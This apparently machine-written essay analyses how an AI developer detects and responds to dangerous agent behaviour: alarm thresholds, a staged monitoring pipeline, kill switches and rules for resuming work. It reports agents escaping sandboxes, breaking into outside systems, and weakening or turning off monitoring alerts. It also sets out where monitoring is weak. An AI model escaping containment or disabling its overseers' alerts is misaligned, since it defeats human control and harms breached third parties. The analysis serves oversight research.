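| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
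|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| 3 | 37 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| 6 | 8 years | 6.2 weeks |

Doubling the threshold from 3 to 6 roughly doubles the average delay, from about three weeks to about six, but makes false alarms about 11 times rarer. The higher threshold is better if the developer can wait the extra three weeks. Suppose serious harm would follow eight weeks after the rise, and safeguards take three weeks to put in place. With a threshold of 3, the safeguards would be ready after about six weeks on average, but with a threshold of 6 they would take about nine, which is too late.

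If the developer prepared in advance and needed only one week to respond, it could use the higher threshold and still usually act in time. A faster response therefore prevents more harm and also allows a threshold that produces fewer false alarms.

The rule needs a known normal rate, which may change with every new model. It also can't help if the first incident is the catastrophe.

### A cheap first check and slower later ones

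An AI agent can break into a system in hours, so a developer also needs to check what its agents are doing as they work. OpenAI described its system for this on 29 October 2026. According to Diario TI, the system has four stages, each needing more computing power than the one before:

1. Probes read the model's internal activity. OpenAI set them to catch as many cases as possible and accepts many false alarms.
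2. A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can read the agent's full history.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares that history with network logs and other records, then decides whether to alert a person.

For less sensitive work, the third stage can alert people directly, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Suppose the first three stages handle a million sessions of this work, 10 of them dangerous. The probes flag 95% of the dangerous sessions and 5% of the harmless ones. The second and third stages each pass on 95% of the dangerous sessions they receive and 2% of the harmless ones. The second stage then reads only about 50,000 sessions, and people receive about 29 alerts, of which 8 or 9 are right. But because each stage misses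 some dangerous sessions, the three together catch only 86% of them.

OpenAI sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the second stage to look for what the probes miss. In the example, this would add about 47,500 sessions and almost double that stage's work.

The check is good at finding frequent misses and poor at finding rare ones. If the probes miss 20 cases, the chance that the check selects none of them is

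0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Finding no missed cases is therefore weak evidence that the probes missed none. The probes would have to miss 59 cases for the check to have a 95% chance of selecting at least one. If the second stage recognises only 80% of the cases it receives, the chance of finding none of the 20 missed cases rises to 44%.

If the probes miss 20 cases every week, four weeks of checks have a more than 98% chance of selecting at least one of them. The check can show that the probes need repair, but it is a poor way to stop a particular dangerous session, because it has only a 5% chance of selecting it.

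NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI skips the probes for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and for internal use of its coding agent, Codex. It sends all of that activity straight to the second stage, which checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

The monitors run alongside training without delaying it, so a model may already have taken a harmful action by the time an alert arrives. Someone therefore has to be able to stop the run quickly. When the monitors flag a model's behavior in training, OpenAI leaves its reward unchanged, because a model that loses reward for revealing misconduct in its reasoning may learn to hide the misconduct from the monitors instead of stopping it.

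### From the alert to the stop

In August, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the highest-priority alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to rule out the concern before they are expected to pause the activity. At that point, the pause still depended on staff following this rule.

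OpenAI tested its expanded monitors by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from the July attack on Hugging Face. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff time to intervene, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

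OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check of it. OpenAI also expanded the system after the attack, so the result may be too favourable, like a landslide rule's score on the storms used to choose it. In July, OpenAI wasn't running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on the evaluations where the attack began, and the first improvement was to switch them on.

On 20 September, a model in training got past its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run continued until someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, and that this caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it.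 If the alert had the highest priority, the August rule would have called for a pause within about 45 minutes of the breach.

The alarm worked well in September, and most of the delay came after it. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that every research job must check with before it can get output from a model. Once someone orders a job to stop, it gets no more output after at most 35 seconds, even if its own software ignores the order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) adds that if Control Room fails, all requests for output are refused.

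Control Room shortens only the last step. Even if it had existed in September, the run would have continued while people decided what to do. OpenAI can pause some work automatically after a critical alert. In late October, it was still building a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed such an alert within 30 minutes.

False alarms also limit when OpenAI can alert people. According to Diario TI, only alerts about its most advanced training can reach staff at any hour. Alerts about most other work reach them only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned alerts off for internal use of Codex. An evaluation like the one in July would seem to fall under the working-hours rule. A weekend from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday lasts 64 hours, more than twice the warning time in OpenAI's replay. An automatic pause would be especially useful during those hours, but a false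 alarm could then stop work for the whole weekend.

Outsiders can't yet judge that trade-off. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room to stop work or how often false alerts cause those stops.

Slow detection can make all these response times irrelevant. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government 30 days after that. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another kind of failure in October. Its agents had weakened or turned off some of a monitoring system's alerts while doing internal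 coding work.

### Triggers that lag behind the hazard

A trigger is *lagging* if it responds to the effects of a hazard that has already arrived. For example, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for AI research that fires after three months of progress at five times the earlier rate.

By the time this trigger fires, developers have made as much progress in three months as they would have made in 15 at the old rate (3 × 5). If safeguards then take two months to build and progress continues at the same speed, developers make another 10 months' worth. The safeguards would have to suit models about two years ahead, at the old rate, of those that existed when the acceleration began.

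A developer could make the trigger fire sooner by requiring less evidence. If it acted after one month of progress at three times the old rate, developers would have made only as much progress as they used to make in three months. But one unusually good model could produce a month like that by chance. The CUSUM table shows the same tradeoff between delay and false alarms, except that here the harm from waiting grows with the speed of progress.

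People can check a lagging trigger against events, while an early one usually depends on a judgement about what a model could do. A lagging trigger is a reasonable backstop for hazards that the early tests miss. As the only trigger, it is suitable for harms that build slowly and can be reversed, but poorly suited to faster AI research, which itself reduces the time left to respond.

OpenAI tracks self-improvement, and says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it tracks a capability only if the risk is measurable and meets other criteria. A developer can measure some signs before progress speeds up, such as how much research a model can complete without help. An alert threshold on these signs would give more lead time, although a model that does well on separate research tasks might still speed up research as a whole very little.

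### Whether developers keep their promises

After an alarm sounds, a developer may decide that the promised action is too expensive or that the old threshold was a mistake. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people have already let this happen. The essay imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause development if AI appeared deceptive, broke out of containment in a toy example or showed some ability to act as an agent. It argues that models have now done, or nearly done, all of these things. It says companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

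No company made that commitment in 2020, so none broke it. People in 2020 knew much less about what such behaviour would look like, and some of their thresholds would probably have caused false alarms. A developer should be able to change a threshold after learning that it causes false alarms. The essay's useful point is that a series of small changes can have the same effect as abandoning the threshold, even if each seems reasonable. To guard against this, a developer could publish the old threshold beside each new one and say whether any existing model would have crossed the old one.

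Vague wording lets a developer keep a promise without doing much. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review on the same forum, objects that the level of assurance required is very unclear. Two teams could disagree about whether the same safeguards kept OpenAI's promise.

Some promises also depend on what competitors do. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause at the end of 2025.

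A clause may let a developer loosen its safety promise if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. Withholding a model does little good in that case, but the clause makes the promise depend on the least careful competitor. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of releasing such a model in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If every developer has the same clause, one careless release can loosen all their promises at once. How much the clause weakens a promise depends on its conditions, such as whether the developer must first show that the rival's model has made the developer's own safeguards less useful.

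### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI did stop work several times in 2026, at considerable expense.

| What OpenAI paused | What prompted it | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-running model (disclosed in July) | Failures that existing tests had missed | Limited access, after new tests and monitoring |
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack on Hugging Face | Separate review of each kind of work |
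| Some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and its largest planned run for longer | The attack, and the finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| Training of its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Tests, repairs and a ban on internet access |

OpenAI wrote in November that it had also held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks that same month, but it was not responding to an incident.

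The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer will accept some delay for safety, but weaker evidence that it will follow a rule set in advance. Most of OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong, and the company decided when each one began and ended. The August slowdown was partly a response to a written threshold, but OpenAI continued some Astra work that a strict reading of the threshold would have stopped. None of the pauses tested whether OpenAI would stop for a year while a competitor caught up.

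In a September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company was prepared to hold off on further scaling when necessary. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) notes that he did not announce an immediate slowdown. The next pause began two weeks later because a model had escaped its restrictions, not because OpenAI had failed to demonstrate safety beforehand.

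Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomed the pause that OpenAI disclosed in July but thought it a bad sign that such a step counted as good news. He warned that a developer that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb", because each patch removes a visible symptom and leaves the underlying cause in place. OpenAI defends gradual use as a source of evidence. It is a good way to discover visible, limited failures, but it is dangerous when failures are hidden or irreversible.

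The conditions for ending a pause should depend on why it began. Mowshowitz quotes a journalist's report that Sam Altman attributed the August slowdown to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. Stronger isolation can make a misaligned model safer to work with, but it doesn't correct the misalignment.

### What should end an alarm

A developer can't end a pause just because the incidents have stopped. If a developer stops all the work that produces incidents when the CUSUM total is 6, the weekly count falls to zero and the total drops by 3 a week. The total reaches zero after two weeks, whether or not anyone has fixed the problem.

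A pause with a fixed length is easy to plan around, but the safeguards may not be ready when it ends. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said instead that work would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. This is better than a fixed pause if the developer writes down the requirements before it knows how long they will take to meet. Otherwise, it may be tempted to lower them as the delay grows.

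A stand-down rule should require at least the following:

- The developer has found and fixed the cause, and has searched for other cases like it.
- It has staged the hazard again after the last repair, without finding a serious new flaw.
- The monitors have caught the staged hazards, and the mechanism for stopping work has passed a drill.
- Someone who doesn't benefit from restarting has reviewed the evidence.
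- The permission to continue lapses when the model becomes more capable or gets wider access.

The September pause shows why the search for similar cases matters. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way, and its monitors had rated some of these cases as less severe than expected. Some reviewers had assumed that if an agent didn't get the information it wanted, it hadn't reached the outside service. Closing only the original route would have left these monitoring faults in place. OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent that kind of access, and decided not to put the model involved back into training.

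OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it.

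When a test finds flaws, the developer can fix them, but the discovery is also evidence that more flaws remain. Suppose a system has eight serious flaws and each round of tests finds half of those left. Three rounds find four, two and one, which leaves one flaw. If the next round has a 50% chance of finding it, there is also a 50% chance that the round comes back clean while the system is still unsafe. The chance that five rounds in a row all miss the flaw is only about 3%. The developer should therefore decide in advance how many clean rounds in a row it needs, and restart the count whenever a round finds another serious flaw.

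Outside review is more common before a release than before training restarts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before deployment. The same reviewers could check the evidence for a restart. This would take time, so the developer should arrange their access before any alarm sounds.

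If the evidence is incomplete, work should stay stopped, as Control Room refuses requests when it can't confirm that a job is authorised. But some requirements may be impossible to meet or unrelated to the danger, and a false alarm could then stop useful work indefinitely. The rule should set a date for reviewing the requirements and name the people who may change them, who should have to publish their reasons before work resumes.
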